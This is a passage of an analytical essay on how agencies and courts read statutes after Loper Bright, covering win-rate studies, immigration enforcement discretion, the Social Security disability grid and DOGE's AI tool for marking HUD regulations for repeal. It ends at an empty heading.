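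*Skidmore* respect made no visible difference to how often agencies won. Courts worked out the best reading of an unclear statute in 49 cases and used some part of the *Skidmore* test in 15 of them. Agencies won eight of those 15 cases (53 percent) and 19 of the other 34 (56 percent). A few courts used the test against the agency, for instance because the agency had departed from its past practice. The Ninth Circuit came close to making *Skidmore* the main method for unclear statutes, but Mulvey reports that most courts have not followed it.

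### Compared with what?

A win rate of 57 percent means little without an earlier figure to compare it with. The best one comes from Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*. They collected published appeals-court opinions from 2003 to 2013 that cited *Chevron*, and found 1,558 agency readings of statutes in 1,327 opinions. Agencies won 71 percent of the time overall. When the court applied Chevron deference they won 77.4 percent, when it applied *Skidmore* 56.0 percent, and when it gave the agency's view no special weight 38.5 percent. The article's abstract contains another 77 percent, which is easily mistaken for the win rate but is the share of readings to which courts applied *Chevron*. (The body of the article puts that share at 74.8 percent.)

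Goodwin and Holm's 57 percent covers all their cases, whatever method the court used, so the comparable figure is 71 percent. The 14-point fall is substantial. Mulvey welcomes it as a sign that judges are doing their job again and that agencies had been overreaching. Goodwin and Holm note that agencies used to win about 57 percent of the time under *Skidmore*.

Lindsay Clayton, who helps run tax litigation at the Justice Department, told a conference in January 2026 that there had been no "massive unwinding of the regulatory state" and that agencies' win rates had held steady at about 60 percent. *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'* (Shaw 2026) reports her remarks but gives no earlier win rate for comparison. If the rate used to be 71 percent, 60 percent is a decline. Clayton's former colleague Gil Rothenberg told the same audience that *Chevron* had helped the government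 in many tax cases, and he pointed to a recent Eighth Circuit ruling against an Internal Revenue Service regulation on the prices that related companies charge each other.

The samples also differ. Barnett and Walker studied only opinions that cite *Chevron*, and they left out trial courts and unpublished opinions. Their results varied by court, from 82.8 percent in the First Circuit to 65.8 percent in the Ninth. With only 91 cases since *Loper Bright*, a few extra cases from one court could move the overall percentage by several points.

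### What win rates can show

The largest study casts doubt on whether deference rules affect agencies' win rates at all. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models trained on cases labelled by legal experts to classify roughly 500,000 published Supreme Court and appeals court decisions since 1875. He compared three periods: the years before 1937, when courts claimed to decide legal questions for themselves; 1937 to 1984, when they deferred partially; and the *Chevron* years. Agencies did not consistently win more often in either the Supreme Court or the appeals courts when the law became more deferential.

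Stiglitz warns against concluding that the rules are irrelevant. The judges changed along with the rules, particularly after 1937, when liberal Justices replaced conservative ones. Agencies may also behave differently when they expect deference. Suppose that under *Chevron* an agency wins 90 percent of the cases over its cautious readings and half of those over its bold ones. If it issues equal numbers of each, it wins 70 percent overall. Now suppose *Chevron* is overruled, and the agency's chances drop to 70 percent for cautious readings and 20 percent for bold ones. If the agency stops issuing bold readings, it still wins 70 percent, even though both the judges and the agency have changed their behavior.

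To deal with this, Stiglitz calculated best-case and worst-case bounds for the effects he could not measure directly. He argues that the results are flat because courts are too busy to examine most agency decisions closely, whatever the official standard, and because in the few cases judges care about, any standard is loose enough for them to reach the result they want.

His study is hard to reconcile with the gap of more than 20 points that Barnett and Walker found between cases with and without *Chevron* deference. Judges may have chosen to apply *Chevron* in cases that agencies were likely to win anyway. Barnett and Walker also point out that companies often did not sue because they expected the court to defer, so their sample leaves out some of the doctrine's effect. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the doctrine from the effect of which cases reach the courts.

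Agencies show early signs of adapting. Shamik Trivedi, of the Treasury's Office of Tax Policy, said at the January conference that the department now states its legal authority at the start of a new rule, which he described as a change since Loper Bright. If other agencies do the same, and drop readings they can no longer defend, the win rate could recover without judges becoming more deferential.

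### Did agencies keep changing their minds?

Roberts also criticised *Chevron* for letting agencies "change positions as much as [they] like", which he said left people unable to plan. That claim depends on how often agencies actually changed position. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) traced what agencies did with the regulations that the D.C. Circuit upheld at step two between 2004 and 2024. The agencies often amended these rules to correct errors or respond to new facts, but they rarely reversed the statutory reading the court had accepted.

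The authors accept that some reversals were dramatic. The FCC, for example, went back and forth on whether the law let it impose net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. But they argue that such cases were unusual, and conclude that courts should be very reluctant to disturb rulings from the *Chevron* years because companies and agencies have built on them. Those rulings are at greater risk since the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the six-year limit for challenging a regulation starts when it injures the challenger, which means a company founded this year can challenge a rule from the 1990s.

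They acknowledge that their sample includes only rules that had already survived a challenge in one court, so it misses agencies that reversed themselves before any court had ruled. Counting reversals also gives the net neutrality rules the same weight as a minor technical regulation. The study is good evidence that agencies did not constantly change course, but weaker evidence that the changes they made were unimportant.

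Loper Bright limits an agency's policy reversals only where they depend on what a word in the statute means. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's latest net neutrality rules, and the agency cannot bring them back by adopting a new reading of the same words. Loper Bright does not stop the FCC from changing its policy on what serves the public interest in broadcasting, because the statute gives it a choice. For the same reason, it does not stop the EPA from changing its limit for fine particles.

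### Is delegated discretion the new deference?

Goodwin and Holm describe an emerging consensus that Loper Bright has changed the language of judicial opinions more than the results. They cite *The Great Unsettling*, an article by Cary Coglianese and Daniel Walters, and *Delegated Discretion Is the New Deference*, an essay by Henderson published in *The Regulatory Review* in October 2025. Henderson's title refers to the claim that courts now defer by finding that Congress delegated discretion, where they used to defer by finding that a statute was ambiguous.

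The numbers partly support it. Under *Chevron*, agencies won 93.8 percent of the cases that reached step two. Since *Loper Bright*, they have won 89 percent of the cases in which the court found discretion.

But far fewer cases reach that stage now. Barnett and Walker found that 70 percent of the cases decided under *Chevron* reached step two, or about half of the interpretations they studied. In Goodwin and Holm's sample, courts found delegated discretion in 18 of 91 cases, or about one in five. Courts may also find a delegation more readily when they already think the agency is right, so the 89 percent does not prove that arguing for discretion wins cases.

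Mulvey argues that there is no revival, because judges must now decide independently that Congress granted the discretion and how far it extends. This is a real change from *Chevron*, under which ambiguity was enough to create the discretion. He also concedes that "determined judges" could stretch the category to bring deference back. Goodwin and Holm suggest that agencies encourage judges to do so, and list terms that courts might have read as conferring discretion, among them "crime of child abuse". That example seems unconvincing, because the phrase reads like an ordinary legal category, unlike "appropriate", and if it counts as a delegation, almost any undefined term would.

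The boundary will probably depend on how Congress words each statute. A phrase such as "as defined by the Secretary" gives the agency discretion, but a general power to make rules may not. Jud Judkins, the tax lawyer who moderated the January conference, said that such a power earns deference only if it also gives the agency some degree of discretion. This matters for the many tax rules that rest on the Treasury's general power.

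*Loper Bright* makes one part of a compliant AI executor's job easier. Under *Chevron*, an executor applying the term "stationary source" could face two lawful readings and would have needed a policy on economic growth and clean air to choose between them. Now it has to predict which reading a court would find best. That can be difficult, but it takes legal skill and no policy goals, leaving aside any presidential order about whose legal views it must follow.

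A compliant AI would also have to recognise when the best reading of a statute is that it grants discretion. If the AI treats "geographic area" as a free choice and a court disagrees, the court may set aside its rule. If it treats "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" as having one correct meaning, it will search the statute for a limit on flights that isn't there, and its rule may fail arbitrary-and-capricious review because it gave no reasons for choosing one number over another.

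## Enforcement priorities and disability claims: discretion over individual cases

When the EPA sets an air-quality limit or NMFS sets a target for observers on herring boats, one decision covers everybody. Officials also decide individual cases. Immigration officers choose which of several million people to pursue, even though parts of the statutes seem to give them no choice. Social Security officials have to decide every disability claim that arrives, but the agency settled much of the policy in those decisions in 1978 by publishing a set of tables.

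### Declining to enforce

The leading case on enforcement discretion began when death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop the states from using certain drugs for lethal injection. The FDA had approved the drugs for medical purposes but not for executions, and the prisoners argued that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. They wanted warning labels, seizures of the drugs from prisons, and prosecutions. The Commissioner refused. He doubted the FDA had jurisdiction, and said that in any case it usually acted against unapproved uses only when it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

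The prisoners lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Justice Rehnquist held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, because such decisions are "committed to agency discretion". He reasoned that an agency must judge whether somebody broke the law, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether it has the staff. He added that an agency that declines to act is generally not coercing anyone, so courts have less to protect, and that its refusal resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which has long belonged to the executive branch.

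Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency guidelines for enforcement. Under a statute on union elections, for example, the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a member's complaint and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause, and the Court had allowed review of his refusal to sue. The food and drug statute also uses "shall" in providing that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined. Rehnquist would not read that as an order to prosecute every violator, since Congress uses the same wording throughout the criminal code. He left open what courts could do if an agency's policy of not enforcing was so extreme that it abdicated its responsibilities.

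Justice Marshall agreed that the FDA could refuse but objected to the presumption against review. He would have let courts review refusals, with deference when an agency was choosing how to spend "finite enforcement resources". He saw the shortage of resources as the main justification for deference, while Rehnquist gave it as one of several.

### Eleven million people and the word "shall"

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) enforces the immigration laws against people who are removable, meaning the government may legally deport them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits States’ Ability to Challenge Immigration Enforcement Policies* (2023) sets out the main provisions. DHS "may" arrest and detain someone while their removal case is pending. It "shall take into custody" anyone who is removable on certain criminal or terrorist grounds. Once a removal order is final,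 DHS "shall remove" the person within 90 days and "shall detain" them in the meantime.

DHS has never had the means to deport everyone who is removable. The United States had over 11 million deportable noncitizens and could deport roughly 400,000 a year, according to *United States v. Texas, Explained* (Ray, 2023). At that rate, deporting them all would take more than 27 years, even if nobody else became removable.

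In September 2021 Alejandro Mayorkas, President Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security, told officers to concentrate on threats to national security, public safety and border security. He wrote that most of the 11 million had contributed to their communities for years, and that being removable "will not alone be the basis" for action, as quoted in NIWAP's *DHS Guidelines for the Enforcement of Civil Immigration Law* (2021). Even when someone had a serious conviction, officers had to weigh the gravity of the crime, the harm to the victim and the person's record against factors such as age, mental condition, rehabilitation, years in the country and the effect on the family. Mayorkas did not specify how much weight each factor should carry.

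Texas and Louisiana sued, arguing that officers had no discretion where Congress had written "shall". A federal judge in Texas agreed and threw out the guidelines nationwide. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court reversed him by eight votes to one, holding that the states lacked standing, the right to bring the suit. It did not decide whether the guidelines were lawful.

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five Justices, found no tradition of courts ordering the executive branch to arrest more people. He noted that the past five administrations had all lacked the resources to arrest or deport everyone the law covered and had set priorities. He warned that if these states could sue, others would bring similar complaints about drug laws and gun laws (Howe, 2023, *Texas and Louisiana lack right to challenge Biden immigration policy, court rules*). Three other Justices thought the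 states lacked standing because a court could not give them an effective remedy.

Kavanaugh listed situations in which a court might still hear such a challenge, including selective prosecution that violates equal protection, a complete abdication of duty, and a policy that also grants legal benefits, such as work permits. Congress could also authorise people harmed by weak enforcement to sue. Justice Alito, dissenting alone, thought the majority had not explained how to tell these exceptions from the rule. He compared its view of presidential power to the claim of English kings before 1688 that they could suspend statutes. Kavanaugh had anticipated this objection and denied that the President has any general authority to disregard a statute that requires enforcement.

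The ruling kept the states out of court, but a compliant AI executor could not take that as proof that the guidelines were lawful, because an unlawful policy can also escape review. It would have to work out for itself whether "shall" removes discretion. Congress wrote "may" in one subsection and "shall" in another, which supports the states' reading. But the Supreme Court has said in earlier cases that police and prosecutors keep their discretion even under seemingly mandatory commands, unless there is some stronger sign that Congress meant to remove it. No final ruling settles the question for these provisions, so the executor would have to follow either its superiors' reading or its own.

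Congress has since used one of the options Kavanaugh described. The Laken Riley Act, passed in January 2025, extends mandatory detention to noncitizens who are in the country unlawfully and accused of theft or certain other crimes, and lets state attorneys general sue over some failures to detain. A state could now try a version of the suit that Texas lost. It might not succeed, because the Court said in 2023 that statutes authorizing such suits could intrude on the executive branch's authority.

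### The same statutes under another President

The Biden guidelines replaced guidelines from the first Trump administration that had made all 11 million unauthorized immigrants targets, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Biden Immigration Enforcement Priorities Emphasize a Multi-Dimensional View of Migrants*. President Trump reversed the policy again on January 20, 2025. Executive Order 14159 (Federal Register, 2025) makes it federal policy to execute the immigration laws "against all inadmissible and removable aliens". Within hours of the inauguration, DHS also withdrew a Biden policy against arrests at or near places such as schools and churches, according to CBS News' *Trump officials revoke Biden policy that barred ICE arrests near "sensitive locations"*. The change of policy did not depend on the Laken Riley Act, which the President signed nine days later.

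The new policy still set priorities. The order applies to everyone who is removable but "particularly" to those who threaten safety or security. Three days after the order, DHS issued a memo on how officers should use their enforcement discretion. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS provides guidance for use of expanded expedited removal including for parolees* records that officers could prioritize people who had missed the deadline for claiming asylum and were eligible for expedited removal, a fast procedure that usually involves no immigration judge.

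Suppose an officer has time to arrest one of two people. One committed a burglary fifteen years ago and has since raised two children who are American citizens. The other has no criminal record, but agents caught him at the border last year. Under the 2021 guidelines, the second is a priority, and the first may be, depending on how the officer weighs the old crime against the family. Under the 2025 order, both are targets, and the burglar probably comes first if a burglary that old still makes someone a threat to safety.

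An AI executor in the officer's place would need an answer to that last question and to thousands like it. If its superiors gave it only a target number of arrests, it might start with the people who were easiest to find, such as those who keep their appointments with immigration officials, even though nobody had decided that they should go first.

### Rozenshtein on total enforcement

These choices arise from a shortage of officers, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025), he warns that total enforcement is one of five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency.

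He starts from the thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations now in force. Officials cannot enforce them all, so they choose which violations to pursue, and courts accept their choices largely because resources are scarce. This discretion leaves room for mercy and attention to circumstances. AI could instead detect most violations and act on them automatically. In his example, the President directs DHS to build one system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each of them for officers to carry out.

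Rozenshtein doubts that the Constitution would stop total enforcement. The President must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and one who enforced every law could claim to be doing that. A bolder President might argue that the clause requires total enforcement, since the old excuse for incomplete enforcement would be gone. A system that treated identical violations identically could also satisfy equal protection, and if it made fewer mistakes than human officers, it might satisfy due process too.

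Finally, he argues that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases. Suppose a law carries a $1,000 fine and officials catch one violator in twenty, so each violation costs the violator $50 on average. If a machine catches everyone, the average cost rises to $1,000 even though the law is the same. A legislature that expected full enforcement might have chosen a much smaller fine.

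### Objections to the argument

Besides finding a removable person, deporting them can take a hearing, a place in detention, a flight and a country willing to accept them. If software identified all 11 million removable people tomorrow and DHS could still deport only 400,000 a year, officials would have to rank a longer list. Even at double that capacity, the deportations would take nearly fourteen years. Rozenshtein's argument fits traffic fines or late tax filings much better, because a computer can issue the penalty as well as detect the offence.

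Enforcement discretion also has grounds other than scarce resources. In *Chaney*, Rehnquist cited the absence of coercion and the similarity to a prosecutor's decision not to indict. Both reasons would still apply to an agency with unlimited staff, so it could still decline to act, and courts would presumably still refuse to hear complaints about it. Results would change more under Marshall's approach, because an agency that could no longer plead a lack of resources would have to give a court some other reason for leaving a violator alone.

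The claim that the President must enforce everything is the weakest step, and Rozenshtein offers it only as something a President might argue. Congress often makes enforcement optional. DHS "may" detain most people while their cases are pending, and the food and drug statute expressly lets officials handle minor violations with a written warning if that serves the public interest. A President who prosecuted every minor violation would be using a power Congress gave him, but he could not say that Congress had ordered it.

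His point about penalties is more persuasive, though he gives no direct evidence of what legislators assumed. *Chaney* offers some support. Rehnquist observed there that an agency generally cannot act against "each technical violation" of its statute and that Congress had left this tradition alone when it passed the APA. Legislators who knew of the tradition had reason to expect leniency in small cases, but it is harder to believe they expected it where they ordered DHS to remove a person within 90 days.

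Accuracy matters more as enforcement reaches more people. Rozenshtein puts the accuracy of the best facial recognition at over 99.9 percent. If a system checked all of the roughly 330 million people who are lawfully in the country and got one in a thousand wrong, it would wrongly flag 330,000 people. The calculation is crude, since immigration status depends more on records and pending applications than on faces. But even an error rate that low could produce nearly as many mistaken targets as DHS can deport in a year.

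Even so, Rozenshtein is right that the decision whether to enforce would change if enforcement took few resources. An official who lets a minor violator go can now say that she had more urgent cases. If she had time for every case, she would have to defend leniency as a policy. A compliant AI executor in that position would have no policy of its own to defend, and the statutes would not specify how lenient it should be.

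### From a definition to a grid

Disability officials decide claims that people bring to them, rather than choosing whom to pursue. Under the Social Security Act, people qualify for disability benefits if a medical condition leaves them unable "to engage in any substantial gainful activity". The condition must prevent them from doing their previous job and, considering their age, education and work experience, any other kind of work that exists in the national economy. It doesn't matter whether such a job is available nearby or whether anyone would hire them.

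Congress thus named the factors but did not specify how much a poor education should count, or at what age a person becomes too old to learn a new trade. It also gave the agency broad power to make "reasonable and proper" rules about evidence and proof. With that power the agency turned the definition into five questions:

1. Is the claimant already doing substantial paid work? If so, the claim fails.
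2. Is the medical condition severe? If not, the claim fails.
3. Is the condition on the agency's list of disabling impairments, or equivalent to one that is? If so, the claim succeeds.
4. Can the claimant still do his or her past work? If so, the claim fails.
5. Can the claimant do other work? If so, the claim fails; if not, it succeeds.

Until 1978 the agency usually relied on vocational experts to answer the fifth question. They testified at hearings about which jobs a claimant could do, and critics complained that they treated similar claimants inconsistently. So the agency replaced much of their testimony with tables known as the grid. The grid sorts claimants by the heaviest work they can do (sedentary, light, medium, heavy or very heavy) and by age, education and work experience. If all four match a row, that row determines whether the official finds the claimant disabled.

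### Carmen Campbell's claim

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for disability benefits in 1979 because of a back condition and high blood pressure. An administrative law judge, who hears disability appeals within the agency, found that her back prevented her from returning to her job but that she could still do light work, which means lifting up to 20 pounds. She was 52, which the agency classes as "closely approaching advanced age". She had a limited education and had done only unskilled work. She was born in Panama and had difficulty speaking and writing English, but she could read it fairly well.

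These findings matched Rule 202.10 of the grid, which directs a finding of "not disabled", and the judge denied the claim. Changing any one of several findings would have reversed the result under the rules of the time.

| Findings about the claimant | Result under the grid |
|---|---|
| As the judge found: light work, age 52, limited education but literate in English, unskilled | Not disabled |
| The same, but able to do only sedentary work | Disabled |
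| The same, but aged 55 | Disabled |
| The same, but illiterate or unable to communicate in English | Disabled |

Campbell later applied again, and the agency found her disabled from January 1981. She continued her lawsuit to recover benefits for the earlier period.

The federal appeals court in New York ruled for Campbell because the agency had not named specific jobs that she could do. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Justice Powell's opinion separated two questions that the statute combines. The agency had to decide what Campbell could do from the evidence at her hearing. But the number of jobs for people with her abilities was the same for every such claimant, so the agency could settle it once by rule. The agency had received about 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 1981, and more than a quarter of a million needed a hearing. Arguing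 about the national job market at each one would have added to the delay without making the answers fairer. The Social Security Administration later published the decision as guidance in *SSR 83-46c* (1983).

Powell treated the number of jobs as a factual matter, but the grid also contains policy choices. The same light jobs exist for a woman of 52 as for one of 55. The agency treats their claims differently because it judged that older workers find it harder to move into new work, and it had to choose an age at which that difficulty would count. One appeals court had already found the grid's treatment of age arbitrary, but the Supreme Court said Campbell's case did not raise the issue. The agency's regulations bar judges from applying the age bands mechanically to borderline claimants, but the cut-off remains.

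The agency can also change the grid for everyone at once. In 2020 it abolished the category for people who cannot communicate in English, reasoning that language no longer showed how well a person could adapt to other work. The judges who decide such claims had no say in the change. A 52-year-old claimant who could read only Spanish, and whose other findings matched Campbell's, would have won in 2019 but would lose today.

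### What remains to decide in each claim

The grid gives a clear answer once an official has filled in the claimant's details. Age, education and work history are usually easy to establish. The hardest part is usually deciding how much a claimant can still do, which the agency calls residual functional capacity. Campbell would have won her claim if the agency had found that she could lift 10 pounds but not 20.

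Medical evidence can often support either granting or denying a disability claim. A claimant's own doctor may report that she can stand for two hours a day, while a doctor consulted by the agency, reading the same scans, says six. For claims filed since March 2017, the agency has told judges not to favor the claimant's own doctor automatically, but to look mainly at how well each doctor supports the opinion and how consistent it is with the rest of the evidence. That narrows the choice, but a judge still has to decide whether to believe a claimant who says her back hurts more than the scan suggests.

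Some conditions don't fit the grid because it classifies people mainly by strength. A claimant with severe depression may be able to lift 50 pounds and still be unable to hold a job. The Supreme Court stressed in *Campbell* that the rules apply only when they describe a claimant accurately. Otherwise, the judge has to consider the person's particular limitations, usually with the help of a vocational expert, the kind of witness the grid was meant to replace.

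Judges differ widely in how they use this freedom. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied hearing decisions from 2007 to 2015 in *Social Security Disability* (2017). It estimated that a typical claimant's chance of an award could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge, after allowing for differences between claimants and hearing offices. That figure compares judges near the extremes, and some of the gap may reflect differences that the agency's data do not record. But all the judges applied the same five steps and grid, so much of the gap probably comes from how they judged the evidence.

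The agency has used AI in this work mainly as an aid. *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues to the Administrative Conference of the United States, describes two of its tools. A predictive model identifies new applications likely to succeed so that staff can approve them sooner, and a tool called Insight checks draft hearing decisions for errors and inconsistencies. Neither replaces the judge's finding about how much a claimant can do. Insight could flag a decision that limits a claimant to sedentary work and then cites a job requiring more, but it could not assess whether the sedentary finding was right.

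### An AI in each job

A compliant AI executor would have far more instruction for deciding disability claims than for choosing immigration arrests. It would not have to decide whether a 55-year-old deserves more help than a 52-year-old, or how many jobs are enough. It would also have to decide every claim, so it would not need to rank them by importance. The remaining work would be closer to fact-finding, where better medical evidence would often help. By contrast, better evidence about the burglar and the recent arrival would not show which of them DHS should arrest first.

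Using a single AI for every disability claim would create a policy choice that no individual judge now makes. Some human judges are much more generous than others when the evidence is doubtful, but one system would treat such evidence the same way everywhere. Suppose 400,000 claims a year reach a hearing (an invented figure), and the system could reasonably be set to approve either 50 or 60 percent of them, depending on how readily it accepted reports of pain. The stricter setting would deny benefits to 40,000 more people a year.

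The Act and the grid would not specify which setting the executor should use. Its superiors could write a rule about how to treat reported pain, and the agency could publish it for comment as it did the grid. If they instead trained the system on past decisions, it would tend to reproduce the average generosity of the judges whose decisions they chose.

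## AI systems asked what a statute or rule requires

The Social Security Administration uses AI to speed up claims and catch mistakes, but its lawyers and judges still interpret the Social Security Act themselves. In 2025 another group of federal officials went further by having a language model go through an agency's regulations one section at a time and report whether a statute required each one.

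### A tool for deleting regulations

The officials worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a group closely tied to Elon Musk that President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut spending and regulation. They pitched the tool to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which pays for public housing and rent subsidies. They called it SweetREX after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. Sweet told staff from several agencies that it ran mainly on Google's Gemini models, according to a WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*.

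SweetREX supported two presidential orders. One, which Trump signed on January 31, 2025, requires agencies to repeal ten regulations for every new one, according to Dnevni avaz's *Trampova administracija koristi alat umjetne inteligencije kako bi smanjila polovinu saveznih propisa*. The other, Executive Order 14219, issued that February, gave agencies 60 days to list regulations they should repeal on legal or policy grounds. In its slides for HUD, DOGE noted that many departments had missed the deadline and promised SweetREX could do the work in a few weeks.

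DOGE wanted to use the tool across the whole government. Its July 2025 slides, which the Washington Post obtained, put the number of federal regulations at over 200,000 and concluded that 100,000 of them "can be deleted", according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. Agencies were to finish their own lists by September 1, and DOGE would then merge them. The Post's article, excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, describes the aim as finding regulations "no longer required by law". On that description, DOGE was estimating that statutes require only about half of all federal regulations.

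HUD had reportedly used DOGE's AI tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*.

### From a row to a repeal

Democracy Forward, a nonprofit legal group, later obtained DOGE's instructions and slides through freedom-of-information requests. The released file, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, sets out the process:

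1. The software looks up the statutes that a regulation cites as its authority and gives their text to the model. The slide on inputs lists no court decisions.
2. The model fills in a spreadsheet with one row for each section. In a column headed "Statutorily Required" it enters YES or NO, with an explanation.
3. A reviewer from the program staff picks AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. EXCLUDE takes the section out of the process, for instance because the agency is already changing it in a separate rulemaking.
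4. If a section survives, the reviewer goes through the individual clauses that the model has marked for deletion, and can rescue some or add others.
5. The reviewer recommends a procedure. The guide suggests notice and comment for controversial repeals and a faster "direct final rule" for changes that nobody is likely to oppose.
6. The software drafts the repeal, using the reviewer's explanations. After the comment period it sorts the comments into groups of similar arguments, and the staff choose which ones belong in the final rule.
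7. Agency lawyers edit the drafts and send them to the White House office that reviews regulations.

The reviewer can overrule the model on any row, so DOGE could fairly tell HUD's staff that every decision would be theirs. But the guide makes deletion "the default case". If the model answers NO and the reviewer agrees, the section is deleted and nobody needs to discuss its content further. A reviewer who wants to keep it has to write three or four sentences on why it is essential, whereas a reviewer who wants to delete a section after the model answers YES has to write only one.

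If an office has 60 sections and the model returns NO for 30 of them, the reviewer can accept all 30 deletions with 30 menu selections, while keeping all 30 would take about a hundred sentences of justification. The guide also allows a substantive rewrite only "as a last resort", so an office that finds a rule useful but too strict has a reason to drop it rather than soften it.

The default matters more when fewer lawyers are available to catch the model's mistakes. Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026) cites a June 2025 Bloomberg report that HUD's Office of General Counsel, whose lawyers would have had to catch them, had lost 39 percent of its staff.

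### Nine criteria

The guide gives reviewers nine criteria for judging a regulation. DOGE derived them from *Loper Bright* and Executive Order 14219. The table paraphrases each criterion and adds what someone must judge to apply it.

| | Problem with the regulation | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has no clear basis in the best reading of the statute | What the statute means |
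| 2 | It raises serious constitutional concerns | What the Constitution allows |
| 3 | It rests on an unlawful delegation, or makes fundamental policy decisions that Congress did not specify | How much guidance Congress gave |
| 4 | It addresses a major issue without clear authorization | How big the issue is and how clear the statute is |
| 5 | Its costs to private parties seem to outweigh its public benefits | What the costs and benefits are worth |
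| 6 | It holds back innovation or economic development | Whether the harm is justified |
| 7 | It puts undue burdens on small businesses | How much burden is too much |
| 8 | It only repeats the statute | Whether it adds anything useful |
| 9 | It treats people differently by race | Whether it does so, whatever its intent |

The guide describes criteria 5 to 7 as policy considerations, and they have no bearing on what a statute requires. They come from the executive order, not from *Loper Bright*, which concerns only how courts should read statutes. An administration may have good reasons to repeal a costly rule, but some statutes forbid it to use cost as the reason. Under *Whitman*, for example, the EPA may not consider cost when it sets an air-quality limit. A reviewer who applied criterion 5 to that limit would rely on a factor Congress ruled out. The model might miss the problem too,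 because the *Whitman* ruling isn't in the text of section 109.

Criterion 3 also departs from current law. The intelligible-principle test lets agencies make large policy decisions, so a model that applied it would almost never find an unlawful delegation. A model that looked for "fundamental policy decisions not specified by Congress" could find them in the FCC's telephone subsidies, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

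WIRED, quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE Is in Its AI Era*, described the HUD project as a search for regulations that go beyond the strictest interpretation of the law. *Loper Bright* calls for the best interpretation, which may be broader. The choice between these standards would affect many rows of the spreadsheet, and the released file does not settle which one the model applied. DOGE wrote more than 8,000 words of instructions for the model and made a slide titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". The government released only the slide's title, citing a freedom-of-information exemption that protects internal deliberations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how firm a statutory basis a section needed for a YES.

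### When "required" has no yes-or-no answer

Even with a published threshold, many sections would have no single correct answer. In an invented example, a statute orders HUD to make a rule giving tenants "reasonable" notice before an inspection, and HUD chooses 24 hours. The answer is YES if the question is whether HUD must have a rule, but NO if it is whether the rule must say 24 hours, since 48 would also be reasonable.

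If the model looked only at a rule's content, it would also answer NO for a notice period of 12 or 48 hours. HUD could then delete any notice rule it wrote, even though Congress had ordered it to have one. A statute requires a particular rule only if it leaves the agency exactly one lawful option, so every version of the rule fails the test whenever the agency has policy discretion.

The word "required" also leaves out rules that Congress allowed but did not order. Here is how the question works for three provisions described earlier.

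| What Congress wrote | The rule | Is the rule lawful? | Does the statute require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Social Security formula that starts with 90 percent of the first slice of earnings | A regulation repeating the formula | Yes | It requires the 90 percent, with or without a regulation |
| An order to set an air-quality limit "requisite to protect the public health" | 9 micrograms of fine particles | Yes, according to the D.C. Circuit in 2026 | It requires a limit, but not 9 |
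| Permission for fishing plans to require observers | Herring boats pay for observers, with a target of half of all trips | Yes, according to a trial judge in 2025 (the companies have appealed) | No |

A tool that checks whether the statute requires the herring rule would return NO and mark the rule for deletion, even though the judge upheld it because Congress had delegated the decision to the agency. The Social Security regulation could also be deleted, under criterion 8, because it repeats the statute.

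An administration may repeal a rule that it has no duty to keep, provided it gives reasons. That is a policy choice, but the spreadsheet records it as a finding about the law. The guide partly allows for this by letting reviewers answer DISAGREE when a section is "necessary for another reason". The reviewer then has to justify keeping the rule, while nobody has to justify dropping it beyond agreeing with the model.

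### What came of it

One HUD employee told the Washington Post that the tool had misread the law in several places. As Dnevni avaz relays the remark, the AI had misread language that was correct. This is one person's account, and neither the press reports nor the released slides give an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 1,083 sections the tool got wrong. James Burnham, formerly DOGE's chief lawyer, defended the use of AI as a sensible way to make progress in limited time. A White House spokesman said the work was at an early stage.

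It is also unclear whether any repeal resulted. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* (May 2026) cites a person familiar with the released documents, who said that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, would show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. HUD's public inventory of its AI systems does not list SweetREX. In October, FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* reported that it was still unclear whether HUD had ever used the tool. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 reports of 1,083 decisions, unless staff reviewed the spreadsheet and the agency then did nothing with the results.

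DOGE had aimed to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 20, 2026. According to Sanders (2026), the head of the government's personnel office announced in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed, and later clarified the remark.

The idea has continued since the group ended. In January 2026 a Republican congressman, Blake Moore, introduced a bill that would have the White House budget office run a yearly AI review of federal regulations for redundant and outdated rules, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026). The agency concerned would decide what to do about each rule, and the sponsors said they did not want "automatic cuts". Looking for redundant rules is a narrower task than looking for rules that no statute requires. Identifying outdated rules is harder, because an old rule can still do what Congress wanted.

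### Would a court accept the results?

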